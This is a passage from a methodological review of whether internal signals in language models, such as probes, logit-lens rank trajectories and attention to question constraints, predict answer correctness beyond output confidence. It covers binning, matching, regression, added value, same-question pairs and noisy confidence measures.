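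The harm from wide bins depends on how closely the signature follows confidence within each bin. Liang, Guo and colleagues studied image classifiers in which each layer decides how much to draw on each earlier layer, and asked whether spreading this "routing" evenly was a sign of error. They used 15 bins on 10,000 test images. When they simulated data in which routing carried no extra information, their test gave a false alarm at most 5.45% of the time, against an intended 5%, even with only ten bins.

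Bins with few images caused more trouble. The test statistic was the largest accuracy gap in any bin between images with low and high routing entropy. In one network this gap reached 34.5 percentage points (p = 0.038), but the average gap, weighted by bin size, was only 1.6 points. Two retrained versions of the same network had p-values of 0.48 and 0.70. A weighted average is therefore a safer summary than the largest gap.

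### One-to-one matching

Matching pairs answers by confidence, without fixed boundaries. The researcher tries to pair each wrong answer with a correct answer that hasn't already been used and whose confidence differs by no more than a set tolerance, then discards any unpaired answers. The result is the percentage of pairs in which the correct answer has the higher signature value, with 50% as chance.

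The tolerance should be on the log-odds scale too. A tolerance of 0.05 in probability allows a match between answers at 0.94 and 0.99, yet a calibrated model is wrong six times as often at 0.94 as at 0.99. As with bins, the way to check the result is to confirm that confidence has an AUROC close to 0.5 in the matched sample.

Matching can discard a lot of data. With a calibrated model and evenly spread confidence, 1,000 answers yield at most 250 pairs, because few low-confidence answers are correct and few high-confidence answers are wrong. Only about 5 of those pairs lie above 0.9, so getting 100 such pairs would take about 20,000 questions. An overconfident model makes more high-confidence errors, so fewer questions would be enough. *Confounds in neuroimaging* describes the same loss in brain research, where matching men and women on physical strength would remove much of the data at both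 extremes and narrow the range to which a result applies.

The answers that remain are also unusual. Low-confidence correct answers include lucky guesses, where the model recalled nothing but happened to pick the right token. Suppose a signature is strong in 80% of recalled answers and 30% of guesses, whether right or wrong. If, at low confidence, three quarters of the correct answers and all of the errors are guesses, the signature is strong in 42.5% of correct answers and 30% of errors. That gap is 12.5 points, although the gap between recalled and guessed answers is 50. A small difference at low confidence is therefore weak evidence against a signature of recall.

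Selecting a matched subset of answers can also make a signature look better than it is. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, trained classifiers to tell men's brain scans from women's while controlling for brain size. When they balanced brain size by dropping scans, the classifiers did better than they should have. Using simulations, they traced this to the selection, which tended to remove the cases hardest to classify. A correctness probe's accuracy could be inflated in the same way if researchers train and test it on a matched subset.

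### Regression and the residual

Regression keeps all the data. One version fits a curve that predicts the signature from confidence, subtracts the prediction, and tests whether the remainder, the *residual*, still separates correct from wrong answers:

$$r = S - \hat{S}(C)$$

If the reduction claim holds and the curve is right, the residual has an average of zero at every confidence level for both correct and wrong answers. Its AUROC should then be near 0.5, though it can stray if the residual's distribution is lopsided in a way that changes with confidence. The other version leaves the signature alone and puts both variables into one model of correctness:

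$$\log\frac{P(Y=1)}{P(Y=0)} = \alpha + \beta\,\log\frac{C}{1-C} + \gamma S$$

A value of $\gamma$ clearly different from zero counts against the reduction claim.

The residual test also works for outcomes other than correctness. Kumaran and colleagues looked in the Gemma model's hidden states for a signal of correctness that its two confidence measures did not account for, and tested whether that signal predicted when the model would abstain. They found no sign that it did (AUROC 0.51).

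Both versions assume that the researcher has chosen the right shape for the relationship between confidence and the signature. If the signature rises steeply with confidence near 1 and the researcher fits a straight line, some of the effect of confidence stays in the residual. Fitting a flexible curve, or using the log-odds instead of the raw probability, reduces the problem.

A probe takes thousands of hidden-state dimensions as input, so the usual procedure is to remove the confound from each dimension separately and then train the probe on the residuals. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) does this for prompt length, and the probe's AUROC drops from 0.881 to 0.842. The same procedure would work for confidence.

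Measured performance can depend on when a confound is regressed out. Snoek and colleagues found that regressing it out of the whole dataset before splitting the data into training and test sets biased performance downward, in some cases to significantly below chance. Repeating the regression within each round of cross-validation removed the bias.

A more surprising failure arises when linear regression is used to remove a confound before training a flexible classifier. In *Confound-leakage*, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) tried to predict which bank customers would open a term deposit. As an extreme test, they used the outcome itself as the confound and regressed it out of every feature. This should have made the features useless for prediction, but the AUROC of a small decision tree rose from 0.75 to 0.98. The regression had shifted the features by tiny amounts that depended on the outcome,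 and the tree used those shifts to predict it. When the researchers first shuffled the features to break any real link with the outcome, the AUROC was 0.48 without the regression and 0.99 with it.

Confidence is a much weaker confound than the outcome itself, but Hamdan and colleagues saw signs of leakage with weaker confounds too. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* reports a likely case in real data, where removing sex, age and education from a large set of features made the predictions slightly better instead of worse. Repeating the analysis on shuffled features is an easy check, but it misses leaks that depend on how a feature and the confound vary together. Detecting those requires shuffling the features within each level of the confound.

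### Added value

*Added value* is the improvement in predicting errors when an internal signal joins a predictor that already uses output information:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUROC}(\text{output} + \text{internal}) - \mathrm{AUROC}(\text{output})$$

The AUROC that a probe adds to a baseline is different from the gap between the probe's AUROC and that of confidence, which *Detection Without Correction* and *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) report. It is also different from the probe's AUROC after adjustment. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), one probe has an AUROC of 0.81 alone and 0.73 after controls, but it adds only 0.04 to a baseline built from the text.

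Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, use this definition and describe their procedure in unusual detail. They divide the output information into five blocks: which answer the model gave, its surface form, its text, the token scores and agreement among samples, and the prompt. They train one predictor per block and a second-level model that combines the five scores. Then they add a hidden-state probe's score as a sixth input and retrain only the second-level model. They keep all answers to the same prompt in either the training set or the test set, since the probe could otherwise benefit from having been trained on the same question. To compute the confidence interval, they resample whole prompts instead of single answers.

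Added value depends heavily on the baseline. The reason is easiest to see if we measure performance by log-loss, the average of $-\log$ of the probability that a predictor gives to what actually happened. Liang, Guo and colleagues split the measured gain into three terms, which in the notation used here are

$$L(C) - L(C,S) = I(Y;S \mid C) + e_C - e_{C,S}$$

The term $I(Y;S \mid C)$ is the information about correctness that the signature adds to confidence, and it is zero under the reduction claim. The other two terms measure how far each fitted predictor falls short of the best possible predictor with the same inputs. A poorly fitted baseline has a large $e_C$, which produces a gain even if the signature adds no information. A combined predictor that fits poorly because of thousands of extra inputs has a large $e_{C,S}$, which can hide a real gain.

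A weak baseline therefore makes the internal signal look more useful than it is. When Li and colleagues left the token scores and agreement out of the baseline, the gain from hidden states grew even though the combined predictor got worse. Including the model's full response lowered the gain for a Llama model from 0.060 to 0.039. Leaving the difficulty of the question out of the baseline also inflates the gain. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, studied a model that runs the same layers several times for each token. The gain from its hidden states on logic puzzles fell from 0.153 to 0.053 once the baseline included simple facts about each puzzle.

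A very strong baseline is also a problem, because it leaves little room for improvement. If the output alone has an AUROC of 0.989, as in one of Li and colleagues' tasks, adding a signature can raise it by at most 0.011. It is best to report results for the baseline, the signature alone and the two combined.

The way a researcher combines the inputs can also remove the baseline's influence without the researcher noticing. Kirin at first compressed 24,576 hidden dimensions and a handful of output features together into a smaller set. The output features kept about 0.01% of the weight, so the "combined" predictor was effectively the hidden-state probe alone. Compressing only the hidden states and then adding the output features fixed this.

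A shuffled control, in which the predictor receives internal signals from the wrong examples, is a poor substitute for the output baseline, though some studies use it as one. In the image classifiers of Liang, Guo and colleagues, a predictor given confidence and the real routing values beat one given confidence and shuffled routing values, but it did worse than confidence alone. Shuffling also breaks the link between routing and confidence, so the real values can beat the shuffled ones even when they add no information beyond confidence.

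A test that finds no added value is informative only about effects it could have detected, so its sensitivity needs to be checked. Liang, Guo and colleagues planted a routing effect of known size in simulated data and measured how much of it their methods recovered. When the effect was 0.010 nats per example (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms), the main probe recovered between 24% and 59% of it, depending on the network and dataset. When the effect was half as large, the probe recovered at most 32%, and in one setting the routing values made the predictions worse.

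### Pairs of answers to the same question

The four techniques above compare answers to different questions, which may differ in difficulty or in how familiar the subject is. To remove those differences, researchers can sample several answers to each question, keep the questions that received both right and wrong answers, and compare the signature within each right-wrong pair. They then report the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher value.

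Comparing correct and incorrect answers to the same question holds the question fixed but not the confidence. Zenn and Geiping found that sequence probability predicts correctness less reliably among answers to the same prompt, so confidence may be a weaker confound here. The probe still needs to be compared with a confidence baseline on the same pairs. Kirin's probe ranked the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, against 52% for a baseline that used token probabilities and question features.

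The technique cannot test every signature. In "The capital of Australia is", the attention from "is" to "Australia" is computed before the model produces any answer, so it is identical for Canberra and Sydney. The same is true of a probe on the last token of the prompt. The technique suits signatures that depend on the chosen answer, such as the answer's rank trajectory, or that are computed from text the model has already generated.

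It also tends to leave out confident errors. If the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$ on each try, the chance that four samples include both right and wrong answers is

$$1 - p^4 - (1-p)^4$$

This is 88% when $p$ is 0.5, 34% when $p$ is 0.1 and 4% when $p$ is 0.01. Questions on which the model repeats one false answer almost never qualify. The same problem arises when a model is nearly always right. Kirin tried 2,000 school mathematics problems, and only 93 provided pairs.

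Two answers to the same question can still differ in some irrelevant way. In 78% of Kirin's logic pairs, the conclusion came sooner in the wrong answer than in the right one. The probe picked the correct answer in 76% of those pairs and in 52% of the rest, so it was probably detecting the early conclusion or something that goes with it. Whether an early conclusion counts as a confound depends on what the researcher wants to know.

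### When the confidence measure is noisy

All the methods that hold confidence equal do so for measured confidence, which may be a rough proxy for the confidence the researcher has in mind. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the consequences with a simulation of 120 summer days on which heat alone linked ice-cream sales to swimming-pool deaths. The two had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, as it should, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt left a statistically significant correlation of 0.33. This spurious link appeared in 92% of 10,000 repeated simulations.

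*Residual confounding* is the confounding that remains after an imperfect adjustment. Its size depends on the *reliability* of the confidence measure, which is the share of the measure's variance that reflects true confidence rather than noise. In a simple linear model where true confidence explains the whole link between signature and correctness, controlling for a measure with reliability $\alpha$ leaves a fraction $1-\alpha$ of their original covariance.

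For agreement among sampled answers, we can work this out. Let the measure be the share of $n$ samples that match the model's main answer, and let the true rate of agreement vary evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The reliability is then

$$\alpha = \frac{n}{n+2}$$

With three samples it is 0.6, so 40% of the original covariance would remain after the adjustment. With 50 samples it is 0.96, and 4% would remain. Three is a realistic number, since *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) uses three samples per question in one of its output baselines. That is reasonable for a simple comparison but too coarse for matching.

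Larger datasets make false positives more likely, because even a small leftover association can become statistically significant. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's scenarios, with 3,000 observations and moderate correlations, a test meant to give false positives 5% of the time gave them 16% of the time at a reliability of 0.8 and 48% of the time at a reliability of 0.4. They recommend statistical models that include the measurement error. If the reliability is unknown, they advise repeating the analysis over a range of assumed values to see whether the conclusion holds. Researchers can estimate the reliability of agreement by drawing two separate batches of samples and correlating the results.

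The model computes answer-token probability exactly, so it has no sampling noise. If the reduction claim is only about that probability, noise can't cause residual confounding. But if the claim is about how sure the model is of the answer's meaning, token probability is an imperfect proxy, and adjusting for it can still leave residual confounding.

### A short protocol

1. Write down the signature, the measure of confidence and the set of questions that the claim is about. Choose the bins or the matching tolerance before looking at which answers are correct.
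2. Record the answer itself, its probability and the output entropy. If possible, also record agreement by meaning; under the assumptions above, 18 samples per question give a reliability of 0.9.
3. Count the correct and wrong answers at each level of confidence, and make no claim about levels where one kind is nearly absent.
4. Compare answers in narrow log-odds bins or in matched pairs, keeping the type of answer the same. Confirm that confidence itself has an AUROC near 0.5 within them.
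5. Measure added value on questions the predictors have not seen, starting from the best output baseline available. Keep datasets separate, and resample whole questions for the confidence interval.
6. If the signature can differ between answers to the same prompt, repeat the comparison on same-question pairs.
7. If a difference remains, check whether it would survive lower assumed reliability in the confidence measure. If none remains, plant an effect of known size and report how much of it the method recovers.

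## Rank and probability trajectories across layers

With the logit lens, researchers can measure an answer token's rank or probability at each layer of a model. Two studies from 2024 proposed that these trajectories differ between correct answers and factual errors. But each trajectory ends at the token's rank or probability in the model's output, so the trajectories may differ only because their final values do.

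### The two studies of 2024

Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, studied errors about facts that a model demonstrably knows. They wrote up to four prompts for each relation and ran the resulting set of more than 30,000 prompts on the 32-layer Llama-2-7B-chat. They picked out facts that the model got right with one wording and wrong with another. For example, the model correctly completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of", but after "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is", it replied that this was not clear from the biographical information. Because the subject is the same in both cases, familiarity with the subject cannot explain why only one answer is right.

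At the last token of the prompt, the researchers tracked the first token of the correct answer and of the model's wrong answer. The percentages below are the highest share each token reached in any layer before the output layer, averaged across relations.

| Token followed | Ranked first | Ranked in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, when the model gives it | 77.6% | 93.2% |
| Correct answer, when the model gives a wrong one | 31.3% | 56.7% |
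| Wrong answer, when the model gives it | 68.0% | 92.7% |

With the logit lens, the probability of correct answers typically rose around layer 20, and that of wrong answers only in the last two layers. Jiang and colleagues also used the *tuned lens*, which applies a small learned transformation to each hidden state before the output layer. With this method, wrong answers often had some probability well before layer 20, while correct ones started near zero and rose steeply. The researchers concluded that correct answers go through a distinct extraction step and that wrong ones are guesses carried forward from early layers.

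They then trained a linear classifier on the emitted token's curve, which can be computed without knowing the right answer. Using curves from both lenses, the classifier distinguished right answers from wrong ones with 87.9% accuracy on Llama-2-7B-chat and between 82.2% and 87.8% on three other models. They did not compare it with a classifier that used only the output probability.

In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) looked for the point where recall fails. They used about 80,000 prompts, each with a single correct answer, to test Llama-2 (7 billion parameters, 50% accuracy), Pythia (6.9 billion, 25%) and GPT-J (6 billion, 27%). For each prompt, they recorded the best rank that the correct answer reached in any layer's MLP output. They measured this at the last token of the subject, where the early MLPs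 gather facts about the subject, rather than at the end of the prompt.

Yu and colleagues counted a fact as retrieved if this rank was within the top 1% of the vocabulary (the top 320 tokens for Llama-2 and the top 502 for Pythia and GPT-J). The vast majority of correctly answered prompts met this threshold. They called an error an *enrichment* failure if the correct answer never met the threshold, and an *extraction* failure if it did but attention in the upper layers did not select it. Extraction failures made up 77.9% of the errors in Llama-2, 69.8% in Pythia and 32.7% in GPT-J.

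An intervention supported the distinction between enrichment and extraction failures. The researchers added noise to the subject until the model preferred the right answer, then swapped single activations between the noisy and original runs. Early MLPs had the largest effect on enrichment failures, and upper attention layers had the largest effect on extraction failures.

The 1% threshold is lenient, however. If a token's rank were random and independent in each layer, the token would have about a 27% chance ($1 - 0.99^{32}$) of entering the top 1% at least once in 32 layers. For GPT-J's 28 layers the chance is 25%, not far below its 32.7% share of extraction failures. This is only a rough guide because real layers are not independent. Still, GPT-J may never have retrieved the fact in many of the errors that count as extraction failures.

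Yu and colleagues also measured output entropy, but only to compare the two kinds of error. They describe the models as less certain in enrichment failures, but the average entropy they report is lower for those failures (4.54) than for extraction failures (4.76), which suggests the opposite. They report no entropy for correct answers, so these measurements cannot show whether the rank provides any information beyond output confidence.

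### Following the correct answer

If a model always emits its top-ranked token, a one-token answer is right exactly when the correct token ranks first at the last layer. The correct token's rank at that layer therefore separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, whatever happens inside the model. Each layer only adds to the hidden state, so the ranking one or two layers earlier is usually similar, and part of the separation appears there too.

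A toy model shows how far back this effect can reach. Let two tokens compete for first place, and let each of 32 layers add an independent random amount, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero, to the gap between their scores. No layer retrieves anything. The probability that the eventual winner is already ahead after layer $k$ is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{\frac{k}{32}}$$

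| After layer | Correct token ahead, among right answers | Correct token ahead, among wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 67% | 33% |
| 16 | 75% | 25% |
| 24 | 83% | 17% |
| 31 | 94% | 6% |
| 32 | 100% | 0% |

Halfway through the layers, the correct token is ahead three times as often in answers that turn out right as in answers that turn out wrong, even though this model contains no facts. The difference disappears if we track the emitted token instead, which is ahead in 75% of both right and wrong answers.

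Jiang and colleagues' results show a similar pattern. When they track the correct token, how often it ranks first differs by 46 percentage points between right and wrong answers. When they track the emitted token, the difference is less than 10 points. For top-five rankings, the difference falls from 36.5 points to 0.5. A real model has thousands of competing tokens, so the toy percentages are not predictions. Still, much of the 46-point gap probably arises because a wrong answer is, by definition, one in which another token beat the correct one.

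The same caution applies to cases where the correct token did well around layer 20 but later layers suppressed it. Jiang and colleagues interpret these as successful recall that was later overridden. They may be right, but random steps also produce such cases. In the toy model, a quarter of the tokens that end up losing are ahead at the halfway point.

The measure used by Yu and colleagues avoids this circularity. They read the state at the subject, before the model has to predict the answer, and nothing forces a correct answer to rank highly there. Correct answers could still rank higher simply because they are common. An answer such as "English" may rank highly for many subjects and also be a good guess, so its rank would predict correctness even if the model had retrieved nothing about the particular subject.

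A better control would be to compare runners-up, the tokens with the second-highest output probability. A runner-up is sometimes correct when the model answers wrongly, but always incorrect when the model answers correctly, as long as the question has only one right answer. Researchers could compare correct and incorrect runners-up that have the same final probability and whose winning tokens also have the same probability. If the correct ones ranked higher in the middle layers, the model would have retained some trace of the fact beyond what these output probabilities reveal. Neither of the 2024 studies made this comparison. It requires knowing the right answer, so it would test recall rather than detect errors.

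### Following the emitted answer

The emitted token has a final rank of 1 whether it is right or wrong, so tracking it avoids the circular definition. But its probability curve ends at the answer-token probability, which tends to be higher for correct answers. Jiang and colleagues note that wrong answers did not reach a notably high probability at the final layer. Their classifier received one value per layer, presumably including the final layer, and may have relied largely on the final layer's value.

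Removing the last value would not solve the problem, because earlier layers partly predict it. In the toy model, if the emitted token finishes ahead by $m$ standard deviations of the final gap, the probability that it was already ahead halfway is $\Phi(m)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 69% for $m = 0.5$ and 98% for $m = 2$. If correct answers have larger final gaps, they will therefore also tend to take the lead earlier, even if the path contains no information about correctness beyond its endpoint. The reduction claim predicts that correct answers settle earlier, so finding that they do is not evidence against it.

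The tuned lens strengthens this dependence because researchers train its transformations to make each layer's reading match the model's final output distribution as closely as possible. A tuned-lens curve is therefore a series of predictions of the output, and an earlier rise may mean only that the output was easier to predict.

The type of answer may explain why wrong answers had some probability in the early layers. Jiang and colleagues sorted a sample of about 200 errors by hand, and only a little over half named a wrong entity. The others expressed uncertainty or were irrelevant, like the reply about Isaac Barrow. Such replies often begin with a common word such as "not", which is a plausible continuation of "It is" before the model has processed the question. The early probability may therefore come from common words rather than from factual errors, and a classifier could use the difference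 without detecting any failure of recall.

### A fair test

To test the reduction claim, researchers need to know whether the curve up to some layer $k$ predicts correctness once they know where it ends. Let $x_1, \dots, x_k$ be the emitted token's ranks or probabilities up to that layer, and let $C$ be the output confidence. The added value of the trajectory is then

$$\Delta_k = \mathrm{AUROC}(C, x_1, \dots, x_k) - \mathrm{AUROC}(C)$$

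Under the reduction claim, $\Delta_k$ is zero for every $k$, apart from errors in fitting the predictors. A simpler test is to plot the average curves for correct and wrong answers with the same final probability. If the claim holds, the two curves should coincide at every layer.

Here $C$ should include at least the answer probability, the entropy and the margin. The logit-lens distribution one layer before the end resembles the output distribution, so if $C$ omits any of these measures, late layers may seem to add internal information when they only supply information about the output that $C$ lacks.

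A signal at a very early layer, such as layer 3, is unlikely to come from the endpoint, but it may reflect the wording or topic of the question. Researchers can check this by adding the relation, prompt template and answer type to the baseline. In a design like that of Jiang and colleagues, they should also keep all prompts about one fact in either the training set or the test set. Jiang and colleagues describe only a random split of the curves, so their classifier may have been tested on facts that also appeared in training under another wording.

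### What later studies compared

The main result of Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, is that right and wrong answers follow very similar trajectories. They applied the tuned lens to five models on 11 multiple-choice datasets and tracked the probability of the option each model finally chose, counting only the probabilities of the answer letters. This probability rose abruptly at about the same layers for right and wrong answers, but after the rise it was consistently lower for wrong answers.

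A difference in output confidence would produce roughly this pattern. Kim and colleagues had no baseline based on final entropy or probability, so they could not test whether the lower curve added any information beyond those measures. They treated wrong answers as uncertain, which puts confident errors in the uncertain group and makes it impossible to separate uncertainty from correctness.

Kim and colleagues also measured *prediction depth*, the layer from which a model's top choice no longer changes. Wrong answers tended to settle later. In their table, the correlation between error and depth was positive in 81 of 85 combinations of model and dataset variant, but below 0.3 in 58 of them. The difference in depth between wrong and right answers was larger on datasets where a model was more accurate, though the trend was statistically significant in only two of the five models. They suggest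 that more competent models may adapt their processing to uncertainty. A simpler explanation is that models favor their top choice by a larger margin on easy questions, and answers with larger margins settle earlier.

The question format may partly explain why this result differs from the sharp contrast in the 2024 work. In a multiple-choice question, right and wrong answers are both single letters, whereas the open prompts of Jiang and colleagues allowed a wrong answer to be a different kind of phrase.

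In *Entropy-Lens*, Ali, Caso and colleagues (2026) compute the entropy of the logit-lens distribution at each layer instead of following a particular token. They call the resulting sequence an entropy profile. Most of their experiments use these profiles to distinguish model families, tasks and text formats. In an appendix, they try to predict whether a Llama and a Gemma model answered MMLU questions correctly, using a nearest-neighbour classifier on the profiles. Its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.74 across three prompt styles.

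The only baseline for correctness was a dummy predictor that guessed in proportion to the number of right and wrong answers, which has an expected AUROC of 0.5. The profiles also include the final layer, so output entropy could account for the whole result. When identifying the type of task, Ali and colleagues raised the AUROC from 0.77 to 0.90 by using full profiles instead of the last layer alone, so the profiles contain information about the task that the final entropy does not. They did not repeat this comparison for right and wrong answers, so whether the same is true of correctness remains open.

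Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) come closest to a fair test among the later studies in *LLM Microscope*. They tested six models of 3 to 13 billion parameters on TriviaQA and MMLU. At every layer, they computed the entropy of the lens distribution, the rank and negative log-probability of the emitted token, and whether that token was in the smallest set of tokens holding 50%, 90%, 95% or 99% of the probability. They then trained a random forest on all these features. With the logit lens, its AUROC was 0.75 to 0.85 on TriviaQA and 0.71 to 0.94 on MMLU. The tuned lens did about as well on the three models for which they had one.

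A baseline classifier used only last-layer features, including final output entropy. In every model, a classifier trained only on the earlier layers had a higher AUROC than this baseline. On TriviaQA, the earlier-layer classifier did about as well as one trained on all the layers. Because the all-layer classifier also includes the last layer, its advantage over the baseline suggests that the earlier layers add predictive value, which counts against the claim that the trajectory signal reduces to output confidence.

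The all-layer classifier's advantage over the last-layer classifier is weaker evidence that earlier layers add information if the last-layer classifier used its inputs poorly. If the model emits its top-ranked token, the final rank is always 1 and the token always lies within the four probability sets, so only the entropy and the log-probability vary. Liu and colleagues let the trees grow without a depth limit, down to single training examples. With so few informative inputs, such a forest can fit noise and rank answers less well than the raw entropy would. The all-layer classifier is less prone to this because it can average many related readings. Part of its advantage could therefore come from a poorly fitted baseline, and a comparison with the raw final entropy or a logistic regression would show how much.

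Final-layer entropy and log-probability were the most important features in all six models, and features from roughly the last five layers generally mattered more than earlier ones. We would expect this if most of the signal were output confidence. But when Liu and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each layer on TriviaQA with three Llama models, early layers predicted correctness about as well as late ones. The final-layer output is an unlikely source for a signal that early. The question's difficulty or topic is a more likely source, but they did not include question features in the baseline.

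The AUROCs are also not high for TriviaQA. Nguyen and Cao and colleagues obtained values from about 0.72 to almost 0.90 on that dataset using token probabilities alone, though with different prompts and grading methods. On this evidence, the path across layers plausibly adds some value, but the gain may be small.

### Trajectories over tokens and reasoning steps

Some trajectories track a measure across the generated tokens instead of across the layers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recall relevant knowledge and then answer questions from SciQ, a science test. At layers 3, 14 and 22, they recorded each generated token's *attention entropy*, which measures how widely attention spreads over the preceding tokens. They resampled each reply to 101 evenly spaced points to compare replies of different lengths.

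Average attention entropy separated right from wrong replies only modestly, but its variability within a reply was more informative. The standard deviation of entropy was larger in wrong replies at the lower and upper layers on SciQ and on two reasoning tests, MathQA and LogiQA. At the middle layer, the difference was significant only on the two reasoning tests. The share of near-zero values in the hidden state gave no consistent result.

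The main analysis has no output-entropy baseline, so the variability could still reflect confidence. It could also reflect reply length. The entropy of attention over $n$ tokens can be at most $\log n$, which rises as the reply grows. With a 100-token prompt, a reply of 100 tokens raises this limit by 0.69 nats, and one of 300 tokens raises it by 1.39. Attention entropy can therefore vary more in longer replies, and resampling them to 101 points does not remove the effect. If wrong replies tend to be longer, they would show greater variability even without any difference in how the model processed them.

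Trajectories and their endpoints have been compared directly for reasoning steps. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (Cochran, 2026) reports a preregistered reproduction of a finding that Zhao published earlier that year. At the end of each reasoning step, the method samples five short continuations, extracts a final answer from each and computes the entropy of those answers. Zhao found that correctness depends on whether the entropy falls at every step, not on the size of the total fall.

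Cochran tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH-500, giving eight settings and 7,013 usable reasoning chains. The link between the shape of the entropy trajectory and accuracy held up well. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, chains whose entropy fell steadily were more accurate than the others by 9.6 percentage points on GSM8K and 27.5 on MATH-500. The number of steps at which entropy rose, a graded measure, predicted errors in all eight settings. On GSM8K, the same model's accuracy was 88.8% for chains with no rises and 47.1% for chains with three or more.

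With the Qwen model, the total fall in entropy (the first entropy minus the last) had a rank correlation with correctness of −0.02 on GSM8K, which matches Zhao's finding, but 0.41 on MATH-500. Because the total fall depends on the last entropy, it will predict correctness wherever the last entropy does.

In an exploratory comparison that was not preregistered, Cochran compared the shape measures with the entropy at the final step. By AUROC, the final entropy did better than the yes-or-no shape measure in all eight settings and better than the graded one in seven. The yes-or-no measure is at a disadvantage because it takes only two values and cannot rank chains within either group. The graded measure has much less of this disadvantage, so its losses are more informative. By the area under the risk–coverage curve, the final entropy still beat the graded measure in six settings.

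The final entropy had its own unfair advantage, because Cochran computed it from the same five final samples he used to label the chains. He counted a chain as correct if the majority of those samples was correct. In a run of 100 MATH-500 problems with the Qwen model, he graded the answer in the original chain instead. The AUROC of the final entropy fell from 0.772 to 0.698, which was still the highest but by a much smaller margin, as the graded measure stayed at 0.660 and the yes-or-no measure at 0.541.

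The shape of the path can still add information when the final entropy is the better predictor, and a logistic regression tests this more directly. Cochran's regression also gave most of the weight to the final entropy. Even if the shape did improve the prediction, it could do so by averaging out sampling noise. Five samples give a noisy measure of confidence, with a reliability of 5/7, or about 0.71, under the assumptions used earlier for agreement among samples, and the entropies at earlier steps come from separate samples. Layer trajectories offer a cleaner test because the model computes its final token probabilities without sampling.

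## Reliance on the subject: attention, knockout and causal tracing

Some signatures describe how much the model relies on the subject of the question to produce its answer. Researchers either measure how strongly the last token attends to the subject, or damage or block the subject and record how far the answer's probability falls. Attention tends to rise with output confidence, and the interventions use output probabilities directly, so both measures need checking against confidence.

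### Attention to the constraints of a question

Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea that weak attention to the subject is associated with errors in *Attention Satisfies*. They treat a factual question as a set of constraints on the answer. A question about who directed *Titanic* has one constraint, the film, while a request for a book by Ernest Hemingway published between 1923 and 1939 has two, the author and the publication date. An answer that violates any constraint is a factual error.

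For a constraint token $c$, the contribution of attention head $j$ in layer $\ell$ to the last prompt token $N$ is

$$a_{c,N}^{\ell,j} = A_{c,N}^{\ell,j}\,\big(h_c^{\ell-1} W_V^{\ell,j}\big) W_O^{\ell,j}$$

Here $A$ is the attention weight, $h_c^{\ell-1}$ is the hidden state at the constraint token, and the two matrices determine what the head copies from it. The researchers used either the weight $A$ alone or the length of the vector $a$. If a constraint had several tokens, they took the largest value, because the last token is not always the informative one. For the basketball player Kelly Oubre Jr., the model attended mostly to "Oubre" and hardly at all to "Jr."

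Taking the largest value can lower the score of a name that is split into several tokens. A one-token name with a weight of 0.3 scores 0.3, while a three-token name with 0.1 on each token scores 0.1, although the total weight is the same. Tokenisers tend to split rare names into more pieces, so the measure may partly reflect how rare a name is.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues collected ten datasets with more than 40,000 prompts and ran them on Llama-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Their best-known figure shows attention, layer by layer, for questions about the birth years of basketball players. Attention is strong in one set of panels, which the text describes as cases where the model is accurate, and weak in the other, which it describes as cases where the model fails. But the researchers chose these cases by confidence, using each model's 25 most confident and 25 least confident predictions.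 Confidence therefore varies along with correctness, and the figure cannot show whether attention follows one or the other.

It should have been possible to compare errors with correct answers of similar confidence using the same questions, because 46% of the most confident fifth of the 7B model's answers were wrong. A further panel groups the questions by total attention and shows accuracy rising with it. This confirms the pooled link between attention and correctness, but again without holding confidence fixed.

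### Does attention add anything to confidence?

The researchers trained SAT Probe, a logistic regression, to predict errors from the attention weights to the constraint in every layer and head. The 7B model has 1,024 such weights per constraint. They compared SAT Probe with the probability of the model's completion, and also trained a combined predictor that used both. The table gives AUROCs for some of the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

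| Model | Question | Confidence | Attention | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Film's director | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 7B | Person's citizenship | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| 7B | Person's mother tongue | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 70B | Player's birth year | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 70B | Person's citizenship | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| 70B | Word with given first and last letters | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe attention as comparable to confidence and often slightly worse. On questions with one constraint, confidence had the higher AUROC in 14 of 21 combinations and attention in six, with one tie. All six wins for attention came from questions about citizenship or mother tongue. A predictor combining the two mostly did best, which counts against the reduction claim, but the gain varied widely. Adding attention to confidence raised the AUROC by an average of less than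 0.01 on the four single-constraint datasets built from Wikidata, an online database of facts, and by 0.12 on the three taken from CounterFact, a collection of prompts for research on editing models' knowledge.

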